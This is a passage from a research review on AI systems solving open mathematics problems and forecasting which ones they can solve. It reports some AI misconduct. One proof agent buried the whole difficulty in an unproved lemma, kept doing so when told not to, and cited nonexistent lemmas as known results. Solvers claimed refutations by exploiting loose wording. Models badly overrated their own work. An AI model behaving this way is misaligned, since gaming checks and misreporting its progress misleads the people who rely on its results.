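Schmitt and colleagues also tried ProofCouncil on 33 open problems. Three were Erdős problems. The other 30 came from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, where the team had invited the whole mathematics department to send problems they would like an AI to attempt.

The researchers had reviewed 21 of the results when the paper came out. They judged five to be complete solutions and two more to be promising but not fully checked. Eight contained useful partial progress, and four contained no errors but little progress. In the remaining two, ProofCouncil had misread the problem and solved an easier one. The complete solutions make up 24% of the reviewed results, or 17% of all 30 problems, which include six whose reviews had not arrived and three whose runs crashed. The team adjusted the program between runs in response to feedback, so these numbers describe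 a system under development.

ProofCouncil achieved a notable partial result on one of the three Erdős problems, Problem 539. In this problem, each number in a set of *n* whole numbers is divided by the largest factor it shares with each number in the set, and the goal is to find how few different results there can be. The published bounds were of the order of *n*<sup>1/2</sup> and *n*<sup>2/3</sup>. ProofCouncil showed that the exponent is 1/2, though the exact rate of growth remains unknown. Under the all-or-nothing scoring of FrontierMath Erdős, a result like this would count as a failure.

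An, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested another program, QED, on 18 projects from seven experts or groups of experts. Some projects contained more than one problem. QED uses separate AI agents to plan, write and check a proof, and it completed five of the projects. The experts confirmed that the proofs were correct and original, and compared three of the results to papers in established specialist journals. The successful runs cost between about $50 and $1,000.

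The five projects in algebraic geometry and fluid equations came from the contributors' current research, and QED solved two of them. The two in operator algebra were well-known, difficult problems, and QED solved neither. The ten probability projects were a mixture of both kinds, and QED solved two. These numbers are small, and An and colleagues do not describe every failure because people are still working on some of the problems. But it is plausible that QED would do better on questions from current research, since a question that came up last month may be open only because nobody has spent long on it.

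### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | Who chose the problems | Best system | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, official run | Bloom, for interest and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| ProofCouncil's researcher problems | Researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich | ProofCouncil | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| QED | Seven experts or groups | QED | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| First Proof, second batch | Contributors who had a proof | ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 (60%) |
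| First Proof, third batch | Contributors who had a proof | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 (90%) |

Better models account for some of this range, but not most of it. GPT-6 Astra was used in both the first test and the last. First Proof (2026) reports that it passed seven of ten problems for a total of $36, but a pre-release version settled only two of Bloom's 68 conjectures with up to $300 for each. First Proof's problems all had a proof of at most twelve pages, while mathematicians had failed for decades to settle many of Bloom's, and these may have no short solution. First Proof also accepted ordinary written proofs, whereas Bloom's test required Lean. Separating these causes would require testing a model on the same conjectures with and without the Lean requirement, and no experiment has done this.

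The way people chose the problems can raise or lower the solve rates. Bloom looked for difficult problems, and First Proof tested its candidates against models beforehand, so both lists are harder than a random sample from the same source. Researchers asked for problems to give to an AI may instead send ones they think an AI could solve.

### What the need for a checkable answer excludes

FrontierMath Erdős includes only conjectures that can be stated with the definitions in Lean's library, or with a few short additions. This requirement suits Erdős's questions about whole numbers and networks better than questions that depend on a lot of theory.

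The conjecture must also be something to prove or disprove, which is awkward for questions whose answer is a number. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes three conjectures, one for each value. A proof that the answer is 6 would settle all three and earn three points. But a model would earn nothing for showing that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved one, although mathematicians might then consider the question closed for now.

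FrontierMath: Open Problems accepts a narrower range of problems. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which no verifier can test. The rest require constructions, mainly in combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI concedes that AI may turn out to be especially good at these. Success on them could therefore overstate a model's ability in the rest of mathematics. A score in Lean is likely to understate that ability, which is partly why Epoch AI avoided Lean in this collection. It wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs.

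Human referees can read proofs in any field, and First Proof's second batch ranged from computability to von Neumann algebras. But the method needs about thirty experts for ten problems, and they have to start again with every new system. The page limit also rules out problems whose solution requires a long new theory.

### The choice the models did not make

These tests are good evidence of what a system can do with a disclosed list of problems. FrontierMath Erdős is the cleanest test because the list was fixed in advance, every failure counts, and anyone can repeat the run at a known price. But Bloom had already read the 652 problems and set aside almost 600 of them, so the run doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have picked problem 126 from the full list as worth attempting.

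The model also couldn't turn a problem down during the run. Its agent had to keep working until it succeeded or reached a limit, so the 66 attempts that ran out of money don't show whether the model could have recognised a hopeless problem after the first $20. First Proof's negative marking comes closer to testing this, and Siege did leave some problems unanswered. However, a system can decide not to answer after a full day's work, when it has a proof to inspect, rather than before it starts.

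Bloom's list could be used to test that kind of choice with almost no extra work. Before a run, a model could rank the 68 conjectures by its estimated chance of settling each one. A random ranking would have a 1 in 2,278 chance of putting 74 and 126 in the top two. Adamczewski and Bloom's protocol doesn't include this step, and now that the solutions are public, the test would need either a model trained before they appeared or a new list.

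## What do runs over large sets of open problems yield?

Bloom left almost 600 unsolved Erdős problems off his list. Other teams have run a model on every problem in a large set instead of selecting some. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the yields of such runs ranged from under 1% to over 60%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what each team counted as a success.

### From 700 problems to four new answers

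From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on the roughly 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's website (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia uses the model Gemini Deep Think to write solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and a built-in checker, also a language model, to filter out wrong ones. The team relied on the checker because they had too few experts to read 700 answers.

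| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the checker accepted | 212 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, quickly cut the 212 answers to 27 for specialists to examine closely. In the final count, 137 of the 212 were fundamentally flawed and 12 were too ambiguous to grade, so more than two thirds of the gradable answers the checker accepted were wrong. The checker may also have rejected some correct answers among the other 488, which the team did not grade.

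Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers were worthless because they answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Nobody had told Aletheia which definitions Bloom's site uses, so it often took a technical term in the wrong sense, which often made the problem trivial. In other cases, the site or Erdős had misstated the problem. Erdős misstated problem 75 in one of his papers, and the site copied it accurately.

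Of the 13 useful answers, five pointed to a solution already in print. In four more, Aletheia produced its own solution and people later found an earlier one. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, and a passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089.

That left four new answers. Two settle only one part of a multi-part problem, and a third follows immediately from published results. Feng and colleagues consider the fourth, problem 1051, slightly non-trivial, but think none of the four would merit a research paper by itself. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original proof for problem 1051, while the fifth thought a step labeled "standard" needed an argument.

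The team spent longer searching the literature than checking the mathematics. The count of new solutions was once nine, but it fell as people found earlier solutions to the same problems. Lean could not have prevented this, because a proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem has been proved before.

The yield was 1.9% (13 of 700) for useful answers and 0.6% for new ones. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading the 1.9% as a success rate for proofs, since the 13 include answers found in existing literature and the 700 problems were only listed as open on the website. At least nine of the 700 were not open.

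### Runs with Lean proofs

Requiring a Lean proof eliminates the flawed arguments but not the misread questions. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran another Google DeepMind agent, AlphaProof Nexus, on the 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write proofs with gaps, read Lean's error messages and revise. Other models rank the drafts, and the agent favours the highest-ranked when choosing what to work on next. It can also pass single gaps to AlphaProof, a system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean. The search stopped after 3,000 rounds if it had found no proof.

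The agent settled nine statements, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. One of them, from 1970, concerns infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. Erdős and András Sárközy asked whether such a set can contain on the order of √*N* of the first *N* whole numbers, and the agent constructed one that does.

The nine statements come from seven numbered entries on Bloom's site, because two entries have two parts each. Two of the statements are variants of the listed problem, one of which Erdős never posed. Two others needed rewording after the agent had proved them, because "density" can mean several things, but the agent then settled the reworded versions too. The remaining five statements belong to four problems (12, 152, 741 and 846).

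Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at the best drafts from a random sample of the failures. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the goal in different words, and it kept doing so when told not to. Some drafts relied on nonexistent lemmas that the agent described as known results. A draft with only one gap left could therefore contain no progress toward a proof.

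A much simpler agent, with no ranking and no AlphaProof, also solved all nine, though it cost more on the harder ones. The team tried it only on those nine, so we don't know how many of the 353 it would have settled.

The same paper reports a second run, over conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences. Gemini selected 500 of 2,649 conjectures as interesting, not famous and suitable for automatic proof, then translated them into Lean. After eight dropped out for technical reasons, AlphaProof Nexus settled 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%.

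In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to newer general-purpose models with a few basic tools. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them (30%) with a spending limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100 with the limit raised to $200. The share settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending and had not clearly levelled off at $200.

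Most of these conjectures have probably had little attention. Zhi-Wei Sun, who has posed many conjectures, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the catalogue lists no links or references for the underlying sequence. Adamczewski used the Lean translations without checking each one, so some may be wrong. Such errors would tend to make the problems easier.

Each conjecture that Claude Opus 4.8 settled cost an average of $10, not counting failed attempts. If the 345 failures each reached the $50 limit, as most attempts without a proof did, the whole run cost about $130 per solution.

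### A public log of attempts

In early 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up a database to record the results of individuals' attempts to solve open problems with language models. According to its website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, the problems come from Bloom's collection and from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. Most of the attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* puts the success rate on Erdős problems at 1% to 2%, with the successes concentrated among the easier ones.

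"Solved" on the website means only that a model claimed a solution. Reviewers can add a label, such as "incorrect", "known" for a result already in print, or "technicality" for an answer that fits the problem's wording but not its intent. Most of Aletheia's correct answers would fit one of the last two labels. Anyone can contribute attempts, so the database has no fixed list of problems or fixed procedure, as the other runs do. It does preserve failed attempts that would otherwise have been lost.

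The Decoder published its article in response to a success that did not come from a run over a list of problems. Neel Somani had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, and Terence Tao called it perhaps the clearest case yet of an AI solving an open problem. Someone then found an older solution in the literature, but Feng and colleagues note that the model's argument was different.

### Four thousand problems at OpenAI

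OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, most of which came from a run over a much larger set of problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, one for each problem on which it reported progress.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 results as full solutions (about 234 problems) and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The model therefore made some progress on 9% of the problems it tried and offered a full solution to about 6%. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results.

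Most results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to $100 to $1,000. These figures cover only the problems that yielded results, so calculating the cost per solution would also require knowing how much computing the other 3,600 or so problems used.

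At least one headline result in the release did not come from this procedure, so it should not be counted in the yield of a three-hour run. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded this result in November. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI said it produced the 7/8 result outside its standard method, and they take this to mean that it used far more computing.

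Some of the results also depend on each other. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that two others used. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. By 10 October, it had repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level. Mathematicians had had the papers for only a day before the withdrawals, so three out of 722 can't be taken as the error rate. Because one error led to three withdrawals, counting each manuscript as a separate test would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

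### Two hundred conjectures at random

The problems in each of these pools were chosen by Bloom, a volunteer writing Lean or a model searching for provable conjectures. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead drew problems at random from OpenConjecture, their dataset of conjectures from new mathematics preprints, mostly from February 2026 onwards. Two language models removed conjectures that seemed to be already settled or that a paper mentioned only as background, and papers from outside mathematics were dropped, leaving 1,924 conjectures. Jenne and colleagues then picked 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

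Each conjecture went through up to three passes. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol received the whole paper and could search the web. It had to return a proof, a counterexample or the verdict "unresolved", and was told that an honest "unresolved" was far better than a proof with a gap. Stronger models then tried the remaining conjectures. They could read the earlier attempts but had no web access.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Median cost |
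|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

The models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, which are candidate solutions to 63% of the conjectures. At the median costs, the whole experiment would cost about $400, or a little over $3 per candidate, though a few long attempts could make the real figure higher. The third row is not a fair measure of GPT-6 Astra Pro, because it was given only the conjectures that two other models had failed to solve, but it also had those models' notes. Seven of its 11 proofs built on the notes.

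No expert checked any of the 125 candidates. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each candidate reviewed it, and 105 (84%) passed. But a copy may well make the same mistakes as the original, and Jenne and colleagues warn against treating either number as a rate of newly solved problems.

Many of the counterexamples were very simple. The reviewing models classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes that survived review as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have the object on a standard list of things to try. The rest came from standard ways of modifying such objects. Five points joined in a ring disproved one conjecture about networks, and the trivial group, which has a single element, disproved one in number theory. In the third pass, five of the six counterexamples required a less obvious choice.

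When a one-point network refutes a conjecture, its author probably never meant to include that case. The reviewing models judged that a significant share of the counterexamples from the first two passes exploited loose wording or a missing assumption. The solvers sometimes wrote that they had refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and then listed changes to the wording that would rescue it. The prompts included an instruction to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended, but this was not enough to prevent the problem that had spoiled 50 of Aletheia's answers. The problem arises partly because a conjecture in a paper relies on conventions from elsewhere in the paper, or on unwritten ones known throughout the field.

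These counterexamples can still be useful, even though correcting a problem's wording doesn't settle the intended question. An author would presumably want to know that a published conjecture needs another assumption, and Feng and colleagues planned to propose better wording for the Erdős problems that Aletheia had misread.

The proofs also varied in originality. Later preprints or revisions of the original ones had settled nine of the conjectures, and the model gave its own argument for three of these. Other proofs followed almost directly from known results, and some appeared original to Jenne and colleagues, who are not specialists in those fields.

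Unresolved attempts with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next pass. The median attempt in the third pass contained eight proved statements, and reading one gives the impression that a solution is close. This fits what Tsoukalas and colleagues found in their agent's drafts, where the last gap could contain the whole problem.

### Why the yields cannot be ranked

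| Run | Attempted | Counted as a success | Who or what checked | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | Intended question answered (13) | Experts | 1.9% |
| | | Apparently new answer (4) | Experts | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős statements | 353 | Proof or disproof (9) | Lean, and experts for the wording | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | 492 | Proof (44) | Lean, and people for the wording | 9% |
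| Claude Opus 4.8, OEIS | 492 | Proof or disproof (147) | Lean | 30% |
| Ivanisvili and Seven, Erdős problems | No fixed list | Successful attempt | Volunteer reviewers | 1–2% |
| OpenAI | About 4,000 | Reported progress (372) | Lean for 42% | 9% |
| | | Reported full solution (about 234) | Lean for some | 6% |
| OpenConjecture | 200 | Candidate solution (125) | Nobody | 63% |
| | | Candidate accepted on review (105) | The same model | 53% |

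Much of the roughly 30-fold gap between OpenConjecture and Aletheia in the last column could come from how the answers were checked. Jenne and colleagues counted the answers a model accepted. By that standard, Aletheia's yield would have been 212 out of 700, or 30%, but Feng and colleagues also used human graders, who cut it to 1.9%. If the 105 accepted candidates from OpenConjecture shrank in the same proportion as Aletheia's 200 gradable answers, about seven would be left. The actual number could differ, because the OpenConjecture models were newer and their conjectures were different.

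The choice of problems matters just as much. Claude Fable 5 settled none of the 68 conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom gave it, on a budget of up to $300 each, but it settled 44 of the 100 from the OEIS on up to $200 each. Both tests required a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. Bloom chose the 68 for their difficulty and importance, while Gemini selected OEIS conjectures that were not famous and that a machine might prove.

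A pool of open problems can change over time even if its name stays the same. Solved problems leave Bloom's list, and the easiest tend to go first, so a model that settles 2% of the list today has probably done better than one that settled 2% a year ago.

The OEIS rows come closest to a fair comparison because they cover the same 492 conjectures. The rise from 9% to 30% is good evidence that newer models with simple tools did better than the older, more elaborate system, at a similar cost per conjecture solved. Since both the models and the tools changed, the comparison can't separate their contributions to the gain.

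The mix of proofs and counterexamples also varies with the pool of problems. Counterexamples make up 21% of OpenAI's results but 56% of OpenConjecture's candidates. Mathematicians have usually already tried the standard examples on a problem that has been well known for decades, but they may not have tried them on a conjecture published in March. Counterexamples fell from 60% of OpenConjecture's candidates in the first pass to 35% in the third, which fits this explanation.

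### What a random sample adds

Results on a random sample of problems can be used to predict results on the whole pool, with a known margin of error. A random sample of 200 conjectures yielded 125 candidates, so the same procedure would probably produce candidates for between 56% and 69% of the papers in the pool. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on Bloom's 68 conjectures gives no basis for predicting how it would do on the problems he left out, because he did not choose the 68 at random.

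Sampling also saves money. In Adamczewski's test, models settled 44 of a random sample of 100 from the 492 OEIS conjectures. He estimates from this that the best models would settle about 216 of the full set at $200 each, and he didn't have to pay for the other 392 attempts.

A random sample also keeps the dull and defective problems that a curator would remove. Bloom would not have put a conjecture on his list if a ring of five points refuted it. Finding many such conjectures in a random draw suggests that "open" often means nobody has tried very hard, or that the author expected someone to settle the question soon.

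The sample's quality depends on the pool it was drawn from. Language models decided which conjectures counted as open, and they wrongly included nine that later preprints had already settled. Most of the pool came from combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry. Each paper contributed one conjecture, so the 63% is a rate across papers that contain conjectures, not across all conjectures.

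The base rate, meaning the share of random picks that succeed, is the most useful result of these runs for judging whether models can find problems they can solve. A picker's lift can't exceed one divided by that rate. If producing a candidate counts as success, even a perfect picker on OpenConjecture would succeed only 1.6 times as often as chance. On Aletheia's 700 problems, where four gave new answers, a perfect picker could reach a lift of 175. If experts accepted only seven of OpenConjecture's 200 results, the limit there would rise to about 29, and a model that could recognise those seven in advance would save a great deal of reading.

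## Can a model tell beforehand which problems it will solve?

To pick problems it can solve from a pool, a model needs some idea of which ones those are before it starts work. The simplest test is to ask the model how likely it is to solve each problem, then compare its answers with the results. Forecasts can do well on this test in one respect and badly in another.

### Calibration and discrimination

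Forecasts are *calibrated* if things happen as often as forecast. For example, the solver should settle a fifth of the problems with a 20% forecast. Forecasts *discriminate* if the problems the solver settles tend to have higher forecasts than those it doesn't.

Suppose a solver will settle 20 out of 100 open problems, and three people forecast its success on each one:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average forecast | Settled among the top 30 | AUROC |
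|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% for every problem | 20% | 6 (a random 30) | 0.50 |
| Ben | 90% for 30 problems, 60% for the rest | 69% | 15 | 0.78 |
| Cleo | 50% for the same 30, 7% for the rest | 20% | 15 | 0.78 |

AUROC is a standard measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen settled problem has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsettled one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

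Ada is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless for choosing problems because they are all the same. Ben is far too confident, but the solver settles half of the 30 problems he rates highest, which is a lift of 2.5. Cleo ranks the problems exactly as Ben does, but her numbers are accurate. Anyone with a record of Ben's past forecasts could convert his forecasts into Cleo's by reading 90% as 50% and 60% as 7%, but no such correction would make Ada's forecasts useful for choosing problems.

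Choosing which problems to try first therefore depends on discrimination. Calibration matters for deciding whether a problem is worth trying at all. At $300 per attempt, Ben would expect to spend $500 per solution on problems he gave a 60% chance of being solved, but he would actually spend about $4,200.

### Forecasts for 87 open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. In August 2026, the researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They told it to include only conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a forecast for each. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 for about three weeks. The researchers excluded eight conjectures that turned out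 to be settled already and five with faulty statements. Of the other 87, the model settled nine. All nine have Lean proofs, though some of these assume geometric facts that Lean's library lacks.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0 |

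The forecasts were very poorly calibrated. They implied about 54 solutions, six times the actual number. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.351, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% for every conjecture would have scored 0.25.

The forecasts did better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. The 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more included four of the nine successes. Their success rate was 24%, about 2.3 times the 10% rate for the whole list. (Khaitan and colleagues report 3.3 because they compare the top 17 with the other 70.) But 17 conjectures picked at random would include at least four of the nine about 7% of the time.

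The nine successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because some were closely related. One argument settled two of the conjectures, and another analysis settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. They also did not equalise the effort spent on each conjecture. If the model worked harder on the conjectures it had rated highly, its forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling.

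Ranking the conjectures by obscurity alone would have worked about as well as using the model's forecasts. Khaitan and colleagues had asked for 50 lesser-known conjectures and 50 better-known ones, and eight of the nine successes came from the lesser-known half. Among the 92 conjectures still open when the model made its forecasts, putting every lesser-known one above every better-known one gives an AUROC of 0.72, the same as the forecasts. Obscurity doesn't explain all of the forecasts' accuracy, since they scored 0.73 within the lesser-known half. The model's only success in the better-known half was on a conjecture it had given the minimum 50%.

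Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often gave high forecasts when it had a way to reduce a conjecture to a smaller question, as if the reduction were nearly a proof. Its only 90% forecast was for a conjecture that reduced to a family of inequalities it couldn't prove. Another conjecture, with an 85% forecast, reduced to the signs of two quantities, which the model also couldn't establish.

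Because the list excluded anything below 50%, the experiment doesn't show how the model would rate problems it considered hopeless. The model might be better at separating the problems it can solve from those it can't on a full list like Bloom's, which includes some that are famous because everyone who tried them failed. That ability would be less useful if the model only rejected the famous problems.

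### Forecasts by a different model

OpenConjecture, the dataset of conjectures from recent preprints, includes a "viability" score for each conjecture, which estimates how likely it is to be solved in the near future. Jenne and colleagues compared these scores with the results of their three passes. Conjectures for which a model later produced a proof had an average score of 0.34, while those that stayed unresolved averaged 0.26. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped so much that a score of 0.3 could belong to either. The comparison also leaves out the 70 conjectures for which the models offered counterexamples, and no expert had checked the proofs.

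These scores do not measure self-knowledge, because the model that assigned them was not one of those that attempted the conjectures. Jenne and colleagues call it GPT-5 Mini in the dataset description but GPT-5.4 in the results caption. Either would be older than the models that attempted the conjectures.

It may not matter much whether the forecaster is also the solver. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how well six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones predicted their own behaviour in tests of capability, sycophancy and other traits. The leading models were not detectably better, and their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. If forecasts about open problems work in the same way, a cheap model could screen a long list for an expensive one. But the forecasts would reflect how hard a problem looks in general, and would miss the occasional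 problem that suits a particular solver.

### Forecasts on tasks with known answers

Research on self-prediction mostly uses tasks that a computer can grade. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that models can often tell whether their answers are correct when asked directly. A model choosing a problem has no answer to inspect yet, so later studies in which models forecast their success before trying a problem are more relevant.

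In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were not generally better forecasters, although Anthropic's Claude models improved from one version to the next.

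A second experiment by Barkan and colleagues shows that overconfidence can keep a model from benefiting from a decent ranking of which tasks it is likely to solve. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, which paid $1 if it solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed. The model could decline any of them. It was capable of solving half of the tasks, so accepting everything would break even on average, and a perfect forecaster would make 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as its failures mounted, and made almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned by the fifth contract to accept only about half, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve. It could already tell better contracts from worse ones, and it began to profit from this when it started declining some.

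All the models chose sensibly given their forecasts, so the losses came from forecasts that were too high. Experiencing failure did more to make the models willing to decline tasks than to improve their ability to tell which ones they could do. This suggests that calibration is easier to learn than discrimination, at least from a handful of examples.

These models are now old, and Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in both experiments so that the models couldn't solve a task while forecasting. Newer models have also been overconfident. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that controlled agents in physical or simulated environments. Before starting, the models generally expected near-complete success. Afterwards, they judged the outcome more accurately but were still overconfident.

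Asking a model how much effort a problem will take may predict success better than asking how confident it is. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate tasks on several scales and found that effort ratings were better than confidence ratings in both calibration and discrimination. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a whole type of task, based on a description of it, were comparatively unreliable. Performance varied greatly even between tasks built from the same data, so a model's general skill at graph theory may be a poor guide to its chances on a particular graph problem.

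Researchers can also predict a model's success from its internal activity instead of its stated forecast. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs called probes to do this after the model had read a question but before it had written anything. On standard maths questions, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the model GPT-OSS-20B on its low reasoning setting. On the high setting, the model solved 92% of the questions instead of 87%, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss. Forecasts from simple probes may therefore get worse as models reason for longer, which is a concern for open problems, where a model may work for hours.

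The probes also needed many questions that the model had solved and many that it had not. Successes are scarce on hard open problems. GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts at Bloom's conjectures produced only 14 successes, on five conjectures.

### Do people's difficulty ratings work better?

Lugoloobi and colleagues also had difficulty scores for about 4,000 competition questions, calculated from secondary school students' performance. Probes could recover these scores from a model's internal activity more accurately than the model's own success rate. But the difficulty scores were worse than the probes at predicting which questions the model would fail. As the model reasoned for longer, the questions that were difficult for it differed more from those that were difficult for students.

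*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that models are poor at judging how hard a question is for people when simply asked, and that larger models are not reliably better. As models grow, their estimates agree more with one another and less with students' actual results. A model's estimate of how hard a question is for people may therefore be a poor guide to whether people, or the model itself, can solve it.

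Much less data exists for research problems. In First Proof, the time people had spent on a problem did not reliably predict whether a system would solve it. To tell whether Bloom judged difficulty well, one would need to compare the solution rate for his 68 conjectures (17 solutions) with the rate for the problems he left out.

Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem AI solved in the Open Problems collection came from the lowest tier. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had posed it with Paul Larson in 2019 and had failed to solve it several times since. The result agrees with the rating, but the tiers mainly rank importance, so this one success is weak evidence that experts can predict what AI will solve.

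Experts also change their minds about whether a problem has a reachable answer. According to the changelog of *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI removed a problem about Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, which are numbers that arise in algebra. Solving it required a counterexample, and Epoch AI was no longer confident that there was one small enough for its verifier to check.

Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues that compared people with models on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures. The models distinguished questions they could answer from those they couldn't about as well as people did, or better. People, too, can be poor at predicting their own success, although results on trivia are weak evidence of how well a mathematician can judge an open problem.

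### Knowing when to stop

The evidence is discouraging on whether a solver that can't predict success in advance can notice early that an attempt is failing. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that confidence during an attempt can match the outcome because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is nearly over. The match shows foresight about the attempt itself only in the second case. Researchers isolate that case by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same stage.

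In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 recorded runs by programming agents. They trained several kinds of program to predict success from the first 20,000 tokens of a run (a token is a word or part of one). By then, the agents had already tested some code in most runs in the main collection. The programs did no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task (AUROC about 0.50). Under a fixed token budget, letting a run continue usually solved more tasks, at a lower average cost, than stopping it and restarting.

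In the same data, different attempts at the same task usually had the same outcome. Much of the outcome therefore depends on the task, which a picker can examine before using any tokens on an attempt. A monitor that recognises hard tasks only after 20,000 tokens can't save those tokens.

Changes of approach help explain why early signs are so weak. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models report their confidence at every step while researching difficult questions. Confidence at the end of a run separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60. On one set of questions, 87% of the runs included at least one change of approach, and the average run had more than eight. Low confidence in an approach is a poor guide to the final answer if the model is about to abandon that approach. Letting a run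 finish and retrying if the final confidence was low worked better than intervening partway through.

A model's confidence in its finished work can also be badly wrong. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their finished software by an average of 20 percentage points, and their ratings had little relation to how well each program scored on hidden tests. On one project, two models recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed scores of around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. Lean can replace the model's final judgement of a mathematical proof, but it can't show whether an unfinished proof is close to working.

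Agents left to themselves often stop too soon. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could submit work repeatedly and have it scored. In one benchmark of research and engineering tasks, 66% of runs ended because the agent chose to stop, typically after about a third of the available time. The agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. Other runs by the same model that had a similar score at that moment but continued gained about 5 more points out of 100, and about 7 on another benchmark.

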